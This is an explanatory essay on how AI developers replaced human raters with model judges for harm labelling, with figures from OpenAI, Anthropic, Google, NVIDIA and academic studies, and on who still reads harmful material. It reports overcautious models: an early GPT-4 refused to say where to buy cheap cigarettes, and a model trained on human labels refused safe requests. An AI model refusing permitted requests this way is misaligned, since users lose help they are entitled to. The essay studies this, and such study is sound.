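OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes two more judgements that a model took over. The first was whether GPT-4 had responded properly to a request. Another copy of GPT-4 classified each answer using multiple-choice rules that people had written. In one example, the choices were a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style (such as a rambling one), a reply with disallowed content, or a safe reply. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 during training for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

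OpenAI's stated reason was that incomplete instructions to raters could teach a model the wrong behaviour. The model might give advice on committing crimes, or become so cautious that it refused innocent requests. For example, an early version of GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes.

Only one of the four options in the example involves harmful output. The others concern whether GPT-4 refused and how politely. Most raters could judge these without distress, although some of the users' requests would be unpleasant to read. This suggests that technical ease and the wish for a more accurate model mattered more than concern for raters.

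The second judgement was much closer to the work in Nairobi. OpenAI had GPT-4 label passages to train content classifiers. In the published example, GPT-4 sorts text into non-sexual, erotic and generally illegal sexual content, three of the four labels that Mathenge remembered his team at Sama using. The passage is a one-line description of incest. A year after Sama delivered its last labels, GPT-4 was making a first pass at nearly the same job, while people reviewed the results and advised on difficult cases.

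In the report, OpenAI's reason for automating this work is that GPT-4 let it build classifiers for new kinds of content faster. OpenAI does not mention sparing raters there, although the report would have been the natural place to do so if that had been a motive. It added reduced mental burden as a reason five months later, when it promoted the technique to other companies.

OpenAI also automated the detection of invented statements, though this work hardly exposes raters to disturbing content. GPT-4 listed the invented statements in its own answers and rewrote the answers without them, and OpenAI used the before-and-after pairs to train its preference model. It did this only for closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, because the model can check those answers against the text it was given. For invented claims about the wider world, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had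 flagged as false, along with additional labelled comparisons.

### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI published a fuller version of the refusal method the following year. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It compared the method with human labelling of the same prompts, so readers can see what raters would otherwise have done.

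OpenAI gave raters a model trained only to be helpful. For each prompt, a rater used it to produce four answers and scored each from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of a harmful request scored 7, and an answer with disallowed content scored 1. OpenAI asked raters to make the scores as varied as possible, generating new answers if necessary, so a rater might have to produce content that the finished model should refuse to write. The roughly 6,700 prompts would yield about 27,000 scored answers.

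Under the new method, a model checks short statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "criticises the user". For each statement i, it estimates the probability φᵢ that the statement is true. The total reward for the answer is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R₀ is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, and each weight w sets how much a statement matters. A program adjusts the weights until better answers receive higher totals than worse ones.

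Suppose a user asks for a fake bank email to trick people out of their passwords, and the weights are 1 for an apology, 2 for a clear refusal and −3 for criticising the user. A polite refusal might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.05 for these features, which would add 2.76 to its score. If the model also told the user to be ashamed, the probability of criticism might rise to 0.9, and the answer would gain only 0.21. Training would therefore teach the model to refuse without criticising the user.

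This method used human labels for only 518 answers, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. It probably spared raters a good deal of unpleasant work, but Mu and colleagues did not give this as a reason for using it. They said that human safety data is slow and expensive to collect and goes out of date when policies change. They discussed the loss of human supervision and the risk of amplifying a model's biases in their paragraph on ethics, but not raters' exposure to harmful content.

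The size of the labelling bill does not explain the choice well either. The human safety labels made up only about 1% of the preference model's data, and almost all the rest was about helpfulness. At $0.67 each, 27,000 scores would cost about $18,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though the total would grow if the company had to collect the scores again with every change of policy.

The problems Mu and colleagues described mostly concerned getting the rules right. Some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. The first model trained on the human labels also refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe requests in the training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the preference model had not learned to penalise refusing them. The team discovered this only after training and had to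 add refusals to the data by hand. A correction to written rules applies to every answer immediately.

Even after that repair, the model trained on human labels answered only 85% of safe requests in a human evaluation, compared with 97% for the model trained with rules. It gave no harmful answers in the test, while about 3% of the rule-trained model's answers were unsafe. OpenAI had thus automated a judgement where its raters' labels were good at preventing harm but made the model too cautious.

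Mu and colleagues took the idea of separate rules from DeepMind's Sparrow, but had a model instead of people judge whether an answer followed them. This required a capable model, since the largest one checked the statements correctly about 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Mu and colleagues also warned that the method would be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as deciding whether an essay is good.

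### Summaries and images at Google

Google's comparison of AI feedback with human feedback, published in September 2023, automated judgements of summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness in the same study, with no priority for any category of harm. Most of the summaries, which were of posts on the discussion site Reddit, would not have distressed anyone. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from collections that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. They gave cost and speed as their reasons for using AI feedback, and these apply equally to all three judgements.

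Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, because mistakes there could seriously affect people's lives. They based this exception on the harm a wrong label might do to the public rather than the harm the material might do to a rater.

OpenAI did not automate judgements of images before text, although a developer worried about exposure might be expected to. Sama's staff were still collecting violent and sexual images for it in February 2022, a few months before the text classifier came out. Automatic image filters are older than AI feedback, but the models that judged answers for Anthropic in 2022 worked only with text, so text had to come first.

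By the time *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) was published, classifiers could do most of the judging of images as well. The team, at Google, studied how often an image generator produces something more sexual or violent than the user asked for. They generated four images for each of 497,157 prompts, almost two million in all, and used classifiers to score both the prompts and the images. People judged only 1,125 pairs, with five or six raters for each. The team blurred or covered some images in the published paper to protect readers, but the advantage they claimed for using fewer human labels was that the method could handle larger datasets.

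### Practice in 2025 and 2026

More recent documents are less helpful for working out which judgements were automated first, because using a model to judge answers had become routine by then. Anthropic's announcement of Claude's new constitution in January 2026 and its system card from the same year suggest that both models and people compare answers, but they do not specify which kinds of harm Anthropic assigns to models and which to people.

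Research on AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, suggests that new safety judgements may now be automated from the start. *RUBAS* (2026) compares several ways to reward an agent for behaving safely. One uses simple rules. An agent given a harmful request earns a reward only if it refuses and uses no tools, while an agent given a sensitive request must keep to a list of safe tools. Another uses a content classifier that marks each attempt as safe or unsafe. Technical ease explains the choice to automate well, since a program can check whether an agent used a tool.

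Judgements about the worst material can be harder to automate because commercial models have their own safeguards. The *RUBAS* team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write training examples partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.1 blocked their requests more often. Mu and colleagues found that a model trained only to be helpful was more precise at labelling disallowed content, but outside researchers usually have no access to such a model from a leading company. Safety-trained models may therefore be most likely to refuse the text that raters would most like to avoid.

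Elsewhere, automation has spread to answers a computer can check. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on "verifiable rewards", which replaces people's preferences with an outside check, such as a program that tests whether a sum is right. It also describes research on combining plentiful but biased machine labels with a small number of careful human ones.

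### Sexual images of children

Sexual images of children are a special case because the law limits what a developer can do with them, whatever its motives. Possessing them is a crime in the United States, with no general exemption for companies that want to train a classifier. A company that finds such an image on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A developer cannot simply send these images to an outsourcing firm for labelling, the way it can send descriptions of murder.

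Technology companies rely heavily on matching to find known illegal images. Software turns each known image into a short numerical fingerprint, designed to stay nearly the same if someone resizes the image. A company compares the fingerprint of every new upload with a list of these fingerprints, so it does not have to hold the originals. Someone had to look at each image before it went on the list, but nobody has to look at later copies. Microsoft introduced PhotoDNA, the best-known system, in 2009, long before AI feedback. Matching cannot recognise illegal images that are not on the list, so companies also need classifiers or human analysts.

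An AI developer can use the same lists to exclude known images from its training data. It can also remove all sexual images, so that the model learns less that would help it produce an illegal one on request. But the labels in Sama's image pilot for OpenAI suggest that legal limits may not prevent every mistake.

The law, much more than concern for raters, seems to have determined which material developers kept away from people. American law on possession mainly covers images, and a company can generally hold text about child abuse. Such text is still among the worst things a rater can read, so a developer that automated the most disturbing work first would have started with it. Yet sexual content involving minors was one of the categories OpenAI's raters labelled for the 2022 classifier, and Sama's workers read such text too.

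### Why NVIDIA kept human raters

By 2024 developers could choose among several published methods for having a model label harmful text, but the chipmaker NVIDIA still gave the work to people. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes 26,541 conversations and prompts that about twelve raters sorted into categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. The prompts came from the harmlessness data that Anthropic had released in 2022, and Mistral, another company's model, generated new answers to them. NVIDIA had at least three people read each item, although Anthropic had used a model to judge answers to prompts of this kind.

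The raters had agreed to work on toxic material and signed an "Adult Content Acknowledgement". Project leads met with them one-to-one regularly to check whether they were still comfortable with the work. All of the raters lived in the United States. Eight had a background in creative writing and four in engineering.

The raters still produced 86,736 annotations, or about 7,200 each. If they did all of this in the project's three months, each judged about 110 items per working day. That is more than the 70 Sama reported for its labellers but fewer than the 150 to 250 the labellers remembered. Nearly half of the items fell into a harmful category, including 66 about the sexualisation of minors.

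NVIDIA wanted a public collection of good human labels because it thought existing safety datasets were inadequate. Developers would use the labels to train and test content classifiers, and labels written by a model might have contained the same mistakes that the tests should catch. Ghosh and colleagues also observed that language models often differ in their judgements of what is safe. They preferred a human compliance team to a model for supervising a classifier in use, because a model might make errors or fail to follow a company's own policy. But they used GPT-4 as the judge in their own experiment.

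NVIDIA addressed the risk to its raters' wellbeing by getting their consent and holding regular meetings, and it decided that trustworthy labels justified the remaining exposure. Whether a developer automates raters' work does not show whether it cares about them.

### Which motives fit the order

The table lists the main cases by date of publication.

| Published | Judgement automated | Who made it before | Main reason given |
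|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Markov and colleagues | Whether text belongs to any of eight harmful categories | Human moderators; raters' labels trained the classifier | Reliable detection in real traffic |
| December 2022, Bai and colleagues | Which of two answers is less harmful | Anthropic's crowdworkers | AI supervision, fewer evasive answers, clearer principles, faster changes |
| March 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Whether GPT-4 refused or answered properly | OpenAI's raters | Gaps in the raters' instructions |
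| March 2023, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | First labels for training content classifiers | Raters, including Sama's | Speed |
| September 2023, Lee and colleagues | Which summary or answer is better, or less harmful | Raters for OpenAI and Anthropic | Cost and speed |
| 2024, Mu and colleagues | Whether an answer follows detailed rules on refusals | OpenAI's raters, scoring from 1 to 7 | Cost, time and changing policies |
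| 2025, Hao and colleagues | Whether an image is more harmful than its prompt | Human annotators | Scale |
| January 2026, Anthropic's constitution | How to rank possible responses | Raters, in ordinary RLHF | None that concerns raters |

Companies may have used these methods for some time before publishing them, so a gap of a few months between publication dates is weak evidence. Each company's choice of which judgements to automate and which to leave to people is better evidence.

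Speed and technical ease fit the most cases. Rules about refusals change often and are fairly easy to write down, so the two explanations are hard to separate in OpenAI's work. The check for invented statements fits ease better, because the definition of an invented statement rarely changes. Unlike the other explanations, ease alone gives a developer no reason to replace raters, but a developer that wants faster or cheaper labels will begin with the judgements a model can already make.

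Cost explains Google's study, which aimed to solve the problem of expensive labels and included ordinary summaries, but it does not explain why Anthropic left its largest set of labels to people or why OpenAI put so much effort into 1% of its data.

Anthropic's decision to start with harmlessness is consistent with both concern for raters and its wish for a less evasive model, so it isn't evidence for one motive over the other. Google's study likewise can't be used to separate cost from speed as motives, because replacing raters with a model saves both money and time.

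None of these developers automated the most disturbing category first. This is limited evidence against the wellbeing motive, because a model that can follow one written policy can usually follow several, and a developer gains little by introducing them one at a time. Stronger evidence against it is that people kept reading the worst text when developers needed human labels. A company would provide convincing evidence for the motive if it automated a very disturbing category early even though the category had few examples and stable rules and models judged it poorly, since every other motive would favour leaving that work with raters.

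## How carefully machine labels of harm were checked

If a developer has a model label a category of harm before the model can judge it well, the developer spares its raters but trains on wrong labels. A person has to read the text to find those errors. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) describes how developers usually compare automated labels with human ones, and warns that the labeling may harm the people who do it. The wish to spare raters can therefore give developers a reason to check the model less.

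Bai and colleagues recognised a version of this risk when they warned about AI systems not "thoroughly tested and observed by humans". Wrong labels could make such a system fail. For example, if a feedback model keeps choosing answers that joke about a user's eating disorder over answers that respond plainly, the preference model will learn to reward the jokes, and the finished model will make them.

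### Anthropic's tests of its feedback model

Anthropic's researchers wrote the 438 comparisons in their preliminary test and ranked the answers themselves, so the test exposed nobody else to harmful content. When the largest model wrote out its reasoning, it performed nearly as well as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the team expected larger models to match that preference model.

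For the test on 254 red-teaming conversations, the team kept only those that both the red teamer and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible harm score. A recipe for poison and a polite refusal would both qualify, but a snide remark about a colleague's weight might score in the middle and be excluded. With every doubtful case removed, the test covered only the cases a model was least likely to get wrong.

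Bai and colleagues also checked the feedback model's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities matched how often it was right. The match was reasonably good, but they measured it on their own test questions, not on the 182,831 comparisons the model later labeled. They did not report having people relabel a sample of those comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the finished models rather than the labels. This can catch labelling mistakes that affect a model's behaviour. For example, some overtrained models gave stock reassurance. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model called the idea false and harmful, then told the user that they were "valued and worthy". The team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought the answers improved, but did not report a measurement of the change.

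The model's critiques in Constitutional AI were often inaccurate, even when the revisions that followed were less harmful, so reading a model's reasons may not be a reliable way to check its verdicts.

### OpenAI's gold set

In the system OpenAI described in August 2023, policy experts first carefully label a small number of examples, called the gold set. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat the process until they are satisfied.

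Suppose a policy bans encouragement of self-harm. An expert allows a passage from a novel whose heroine stops eating, but GPT-4 flags it. GPT-4's explanation might show that the policy does not mention fiction, so the expert adds a sentence about fiction and has GPT-4 label the examples again. Only a few people have to read the examples, and they read each one more carefully than a labeller who has two minutes for it.

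Experts who keep adjusting a policy until GPT-4 labels the same examples correctly will overestimate how well GPT-4 labels new ones. To avoid this, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of risky chatbot answers, used 70% of its human-labelled answers to adjust its system and kept the other 30% for the final test.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finds GPT-4 can improve online platforms’ content moderation efforts* (2023), OpenAI found that GPT-4 could outperform lightly trained moderators but was less accurate than experienced, well-trained ones. Like Anthropic's tests, this result is dated, because developers have replaced the models involved with much stronger ones. But the result also depended on how good the people in the comparison were, and the same is true of later studies.

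### Hate speech on German TikTok

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared human and machine labels of hostility towards immigrants. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties, and a model picked out 25,974 that touched on immigration. Two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labelled all of these, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them. For 1,200 comments, at least three crowdworkers gave a label, and the majority labels formed the gold set.

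People and models both labeled whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. All six crowdworkers saw hostility in the claim that most people who immigrate do not work, but none saw it in a comment by an immigrant who had never been unemployed.

The team then trained small content classifiers on the labels and tested them against the gold set. With 3,800 labels each, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. The human labels cost $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool for $28. Classifiers trained on that larger set beat those trained on human labels in three of four cases.

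Crowdworkers still agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels in the sample of 5,000. The models differed most from people on border control, where GPT-5.2 labelled comments hostile more often than people did by 49 percentage points, and Qwen3.5 by 55. A person who wants stricter border checks may be criticising a policy without insulting anyone, so a platform that deleted such comments because a model labelled them hostile would suppress political speech.

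But the models may have been following their instructions. The written guidelines count demands for stricter borders as a sign of a negative portrayal, and the crowdworkers seem to have applied that wording less literally. Two crowdworkers also gave the same label only 61% of the time on the 13 border comments in the gold set. OpenAI's experts would have treated a discrepancy like this as a reason to rewrite the policy.

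Splitting the task into two questions had already removed other false alarms. GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of the pool hostile when it answered a single question and 22% when it answered two. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the two-question version cut the gap between GPT-5.2 and people from 29 points to less than one. People had also struggled with a single question in a pilot, where their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

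An independent expert relabelled 120 comments from the gold set to test it, without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert's labels matched the crowdworkers' majority label on 88% of the comments and Qwen3.5's label on 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not.

A developer might reduce how much people have to read by sending them only the cases where a classifier has low confidence, but those reviewers would miss any errors made with high confidence. Such errors made up a larger share of all errors when classifiers were trained on machine labels. Confidence was over 90% in 11 to 30% of errors for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and in 21 to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's, compared with 2 to 14% for those trained on human labels.

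### Missed harm and false alarms

In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024) gathered 19,422 videos that were likely to be harmful, using a definition of harm that covered clickbait and gambling as well as violence and sexual abuse. Ten trained students labelled the videos over four months, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. GPT-4-Turbo judged each video from 15 still images and text such as the title and transcript. Three crowdworkers also judged each one.

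GPT-4-Turbo and the crowdworkers each matched the students' verdicts 66% of the time, but they tended to make opposite mistakes. The team later tested other models on 1,660 of the videos.

| Videos | Judge | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | Crowdworkers | 25% | 71% |
| Main set | GPT-4-Turbo | 36% | 25% |
| Retest | Crowdworkers | 21% | 78% |
| Retest | GPT-4o | 19% | 51% |
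| Retest | GPT-5-mini | 29% | 43% |
| Retest | Gemini-3-flash-lite | 26% | 37% |

The crowdworkers caught more harm than GPT-4-Turbo partly because they called most videos harmful. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this. Because 81% of the videos were harmful, a program that flagged every one would have been more accurate than either GPT-4-Turbo or the crowdworkers. A developer that wants to know whether a model can replace raters has to measure misses and false alarms separately.

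The newer GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-flash-lite were more accurate overall than the crowdworkers, but they missed more harmful videos than either the crowdworkers or the older GPT-4o. Both are small, cheap models, so larger ones might do better. A gold set made for one model is still useful for the next, because a newer model can raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful videos.

Two students who watched the same video agreed on whether it was harmful 88% of the time. For hate and harassment, further training from the researchers raised agreement from 59% to 85%. Most videos had a label from only one student, so some of the mistakes counted against the models were probably the students'.

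### What counts as human accuracy

Human labels vary so much in quality that calling a model "as good as people" means little without saying which people. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators judged whether each of 3,000 model answers was unsafe, and all three agreed on 92%. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (2024), three crowdworkers judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 46%.

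In the second study, the researchers relabelled every answer on which a crowdworker or the model had dissented. Against the new labels, their judge, Llama Guard, had an F1 score of 94% on 200 answers. F1 falls if a model misses harm or raises false alarms. The score would probably have been much lower against the crowdworkers' original votes.

Experts still disagree when the question is hard. For *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), three experts relabelled all 1,615 claims in a dataset as worth fact-checking or not, to check labels that people and models had made together. All three agreed on 52% of the claims, and a fourth person settled 73 cases. The final labels were still distributed much like the model-assisted ones.

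A gold set also may not show which cases were in doubt if annotators settled them by convention. The two annotators in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) discussed ambiguous cases and labelled them non-harmful. If they had labelled those cases harmful, a more cautious model would have scored better with the same judgments.

Anthropic's feedback model had to choose the less harmful of two answers, which can still be difficult. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), model judges agreed with trained safety annotators 47 to 78% of the time, depending on the kind of content. An average over all categories would have hidden that the judges did no better than chance, about 50%, in the worst one.

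*IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the safety of model answers in South Asian languages, and 18 bilingual annotators checked a 5% sample of 3,000 answers. Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators averaged 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. Most of the disagreement was therefore more serious than a near miss, although the researchers attributed many of the differences to borderline cases.

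### Dialect and minority speech

A gold set cannot reveal a model's bias if the people who labeled it share that bias. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind study, acknowledged that its instructions to raters did not mention dialect. Some raters may not have known that African Americans use certain racist terms safely among themselves. If both the raters and the model label a friendly greeting as abuse, the check will count the model's label as correct.

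Models have their own biases. *Hate Personified* (2024) found that language models' hate-speech labels were sensitive to demographic and identity cues, but cautioned that the human labels used for comparison could also be wrong. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which tested models on a collection of hateful comments, warned that high accuracy on a benchmark may not carry over to moderation, and raised particular concern about the consequences for specific identity groups.

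Overall accuracy can hide such a problem. Suppose 5% of comments are in a minority dialect, and a model mislabels 40% of those but 5% of the rest. Its total error rate is only 6.75%, even though it mislabels comments in the dialect eight times as often as other comments.

The obvious remedy is to ask people from the affected group to check the labels. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 16 queer participants, most with technical backgrounds, looked for harms in four imagined systems. The group that considered data labelling thought raters unfamiliar with queer culture might mark a drag performance or a discussion of queer health as harmful while accepting similar heterosexual content. The exercise lasted half an hour and did not measure error rates, but participants identified possible mistakes that a more typical group of raters might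 not notice.

The same participants pointed out that queer raters would have to read a lot of hatred directed at people like themselves. *SAGE* (2025) describes a similar burden in red teaming, where people from marginalised communities are often best at recognising harmful content and are particularly worn down by it. A considerate developer may therefore most want to spare the people whose checks would be most valuable.

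### How many passages people need to read

People can do a basic check of a model's labels by reading a fairly small sample of harmful passages. If the model misses a fraction p of such passages, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. So if people check n harmful passages and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n.

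If a check of 300 passages finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 1%. One miss raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. A model may be much better at recognising threats than at recognising encouragement of self-harm, so each category needs its own 300 passages. The table shows how many nine-hour shifts these checks would take at the two paces reported for Sama's labellers.

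| Check | Readings | Shifts at 250 a day | Shifts at 70 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, miss rate below 1% | 300 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Ten categories, below 1% | 3,000 | 12 | 43 |
| Ten categories, three readers per passage | 9,000 | 36 | 129 |
| Ten categories, below 0.1% | 30,000 | 120 | 429 |

At the $112.50 a shift that OpenAI paid Sama, the check of ten categories would cost between $1,350 and about $4,800, depending on the pace of work. A company that trains language models could afford even the higher amount.

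Sparing raters need not mean checking less, mainly because the number of passages people must read depends on how low a miss rate the developer wants to establish, and barely on how many labels the model produces. The same 3,000 passages would be enough to check 182,831 machine labels or ten million. Collecting another 44,000 human comparisons would take nearly fifteen times as many judgements, each requiring someone to read two answers.

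If the developer keeps the labelled passages out of the training data, it can also test every later version of the model on them without anyone reading them again. Asking several questions about each passage further reduces how much people have to read. For *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, one annotator gave 2,959 yes-or-no labels by reading only 644 answers. The tested model's labels matched 92.4% of these overall, and between 83.1% and 98.9% for individual risk factors.

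A developer can spread the remaining reading over many days or many people. *STEMTOX* (2025) limited annotators to 50 toxic memes a day. At that rate, one person would need 60 working days to read 3,000 passages, and several people could share the work. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters of violent and explicit images made about 55 judgements each on average and could leave at any time. If each person read that many passages, checking 3,000 would take about 55 people.

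By this standard, some published checks are small. About half of Anthropic's 254 conversations were harmful, so even a perfect score would have ruled out only miss rates above about 2.4%, and only for the clearest cases.

### Where a small gold set fails

Rare harms are the hardest to check because someone has to find them first. At the 0.04% rate that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, finding 300 such prompts by random sampling would mean reading about 750,000. A developer can use a classifier to search for them, but it will mostly find the kinds of passage it already recognises. If teenagers invent a new code word for cutting themselves, posts that use it may never reach the gold set. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* used targeted sampling because rare harms are hard to find at random, and warns that its agreement figures do not measure the labels' accuracy in general.

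Checking a random sample of passages that the model labeled harmless would expose people to very little harmful content, but it would also provide little evidence about rare harms. Even if people checked 300 passages and found them all harmless, as many as 1% of the passages labeled harmless could still be harmful. The model might therefore have missed every case of a harm as rare as self-harm.

The formula also assumes that the passages are independent. A developer short of real examples can have a model write more, as OpenAI did for its classifier, but testing on 300 variations of the same forum post reveals little more than testing on one. The gold set for the worst category also has to consist of the worst text, so the people labelling it might still have to read 300 descriptions of child abuse, though that is far fewer than Sama's labellers read.

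When a developer redefines harassment, it has to review the old gold labels for harassment and probably add passages near the new boundary. If it redefined all ten categories every month and needed 300 new passages for each, people would have to read 36,000 passages a year, close to the 44,000 comparisons in Anthropic's human-labelled set. OpenAI advertised policy changes within hours, but one person checking 300 passages at the slower pace would need more than four days, so a company in a hurry might skip the check.

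Having more people read disputed comments does not settle how to label them. In the TikTok study, the expert agreed with the crowdworkers on 96% of the comments they had labelled unanimously, but on only 72% of those they had disagreed about. A developer could have a hundred people read a sarcastic comment about national culture and learn only that they disagree. It would still have to decide what its policy should be, even with a more accurate model.

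### Whether anyone checked less to protect raters

Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications on these methods do not describe shortening a check to spare raters. That is weak evidence that it never happened, since a company would have little reason to announce it. OpenAI said in 2023 that people should continue to monitor and validate the results, while concentrating on difficult cases.

Academic researchers have openly limited what human evaluators read. *Tox-BART* (2024), a study of a model that explains implied hatred in social media posts, is the clearest case. The researchers drew a random shortlist of examples, then chose from it the ones 20 volunteers would evaluate, to reduce their exposure to harmful content. They chose before looking at the model's output, so they could not have picked examples that made it look good. But if they removed the most disturbing posts, the volunteers could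 not have judged how well the model explained them.

Two studies of how different people judge toxicity limited raters' exposure in similar ways. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used an automatic score to keep toxic comments to 30% of what raters saw. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) mostly left out the most extreme comments, on which little disagreement was expected. The limits were less of a problem here because these studies collected opinions and did not check a model's labels. The same limits would be riskier in a safety check, because the developer would be assuming that the model handles the worst material well without anyone confirming it.

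*Don't Take This Out of Context!* (2023) had people evaluate rewritten toxic text, acknowledged that the work could hurt them, and said it wanted to develop methods that would reduce their exposure.

Weak checks seem to result more often from cost and habit. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* gives the expense of human labelling as one reason for checking only a sample. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, one practitioner complained that "we don't have scrutiny of how good these judges are" and wanted at least a preliminary test before anyone relied on a model's verdicts. Eight participants reported some human evaluation but had no common standard for choosing the evaluators.

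Concern for raters doesn't always lead to weaker checks. Hakimi and colleagues say they wanted to reduce the need for people to label harmful content, but they still collected 8,150 judgements from six crowdworkers and had an expert check the result. The crowdworkers each spent a little over four hours on the task, knew what it involved and could withdraw without penalty.

The team left one check to a model. GPT-5.2 reread 500 of the roughly 252,000 comments discarded by the first filter, looking for any about immigration, and found none. Even if GPT-5.2 was right every time, under the 3/n rule up to about 1,500 of the discarded comments could still have been relevant. The researchers acknowledged that human readers would have made the check stronger. Nearly all of the discarded comments were probably about something else, so reading 500 would have exposed people to very little hatred.

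## Who still reads the harmful material

People still write attacks on new models, test the models before release and check machine-generated labels. When a developer automates part of this work, raters' exposure may disappear because no person reads the text any more. It may instead move to workers elsewhere or to an equally unpleasant task, or become more concentrated because a model handles the easy cases and people receive only the rest.

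Suppose ten raters each read 1,000 passages a week, of which 100 are harmful. A model then takes over rating 95% of the harmless passages and 60% of the harmful ones. People still have to read 450 harmless passages and 400 harmful ones, so the harmful share rises from 10% to 47%. If the company keeps only two raters, each reads 200 harmful passages a week, twice as many as before, even though the total number of harmful passages people read has fallen by 60%. The remaining harmful passages could be milder than those raters read before, since a model may recognise a graphic murder more easily than a veiled threat. They could also be worse, if the model refuses to process the most extreme text.

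To show which of these has happened, a developer would have to publish how many hours people spent on harmful material before and after it adopted AI feedback, and how many people shared those hours. No developer is known to have done so. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, notes that AI developers often hide their use of data workers and rarely disclose whether they use intermediaries. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore consists mostly of interviews, surveys and redundancy notices. A redundancy notice shows that somebody lost a job, but not whether the reading passed to a model, passed to another contractor or stopped.

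### Posing as a child to test a chatbot

Some of the clearest recent accounts of language-model safety work come from Covalen, a Dublin outsourcing firm that works mainly for Meta. According to *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*, the Irish news site The Journal found in July 2025 that Covalen's workers were pretending to be suicidal people or paedophiles to train Meta's Llama model not to go along with such users. The workers also reported cuts to their wellness breaks. Meta replied that it required outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, such as access to mental health resources. One AI trainer for Meta, quoted in *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, said he had spent "days on end" playing these parts.

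A model that compared answers would not have spared these workers, because their job was to write the harmful messages. Anthropic had a model write most of its red-team prompts in 2022, so developers knew how to automate much of this work too. But Meta still had people doing it three years later.

Covalen also managed a project in which hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, says they created fake accounts for under-18s and sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. They logged the replies in spreadsheets to see how the chatbots handled suicide, drugs and sex. Meta called this routine safety work. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI did not know about it, so if they had published a count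 of who reads their models' output, it could not have included these contractors.

The project was still active on 21 April 2026. Six days later, Covalen told staff that 720 roles were at risk, over 500 of them in AI annotation, according to The Journal. It had already put more than 310 annotators' jobs at risk the previous November. A Meta spokesperson cited the company's plan to automate more content enforcement, which explains cuts to moderation better than cuts to annotation. Covalen's managers cited "business conditions", and the Communications Workers' Union said Meta was cutting vendors to pay for its spending on AI.

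Some of the work seems to have continued at other firms. The union organiser John Bohan said in The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) that agencies still had quite a lot of jobs related to Meta. If so, part of the exposure moved to other people. The redundancy figures also cover both language-model safety and social media moderation, because annotators did both. The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike* describes them as training AI tools to respond to disturbing prompts and removing harmful content from online platforms.

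### Raters of Google's models

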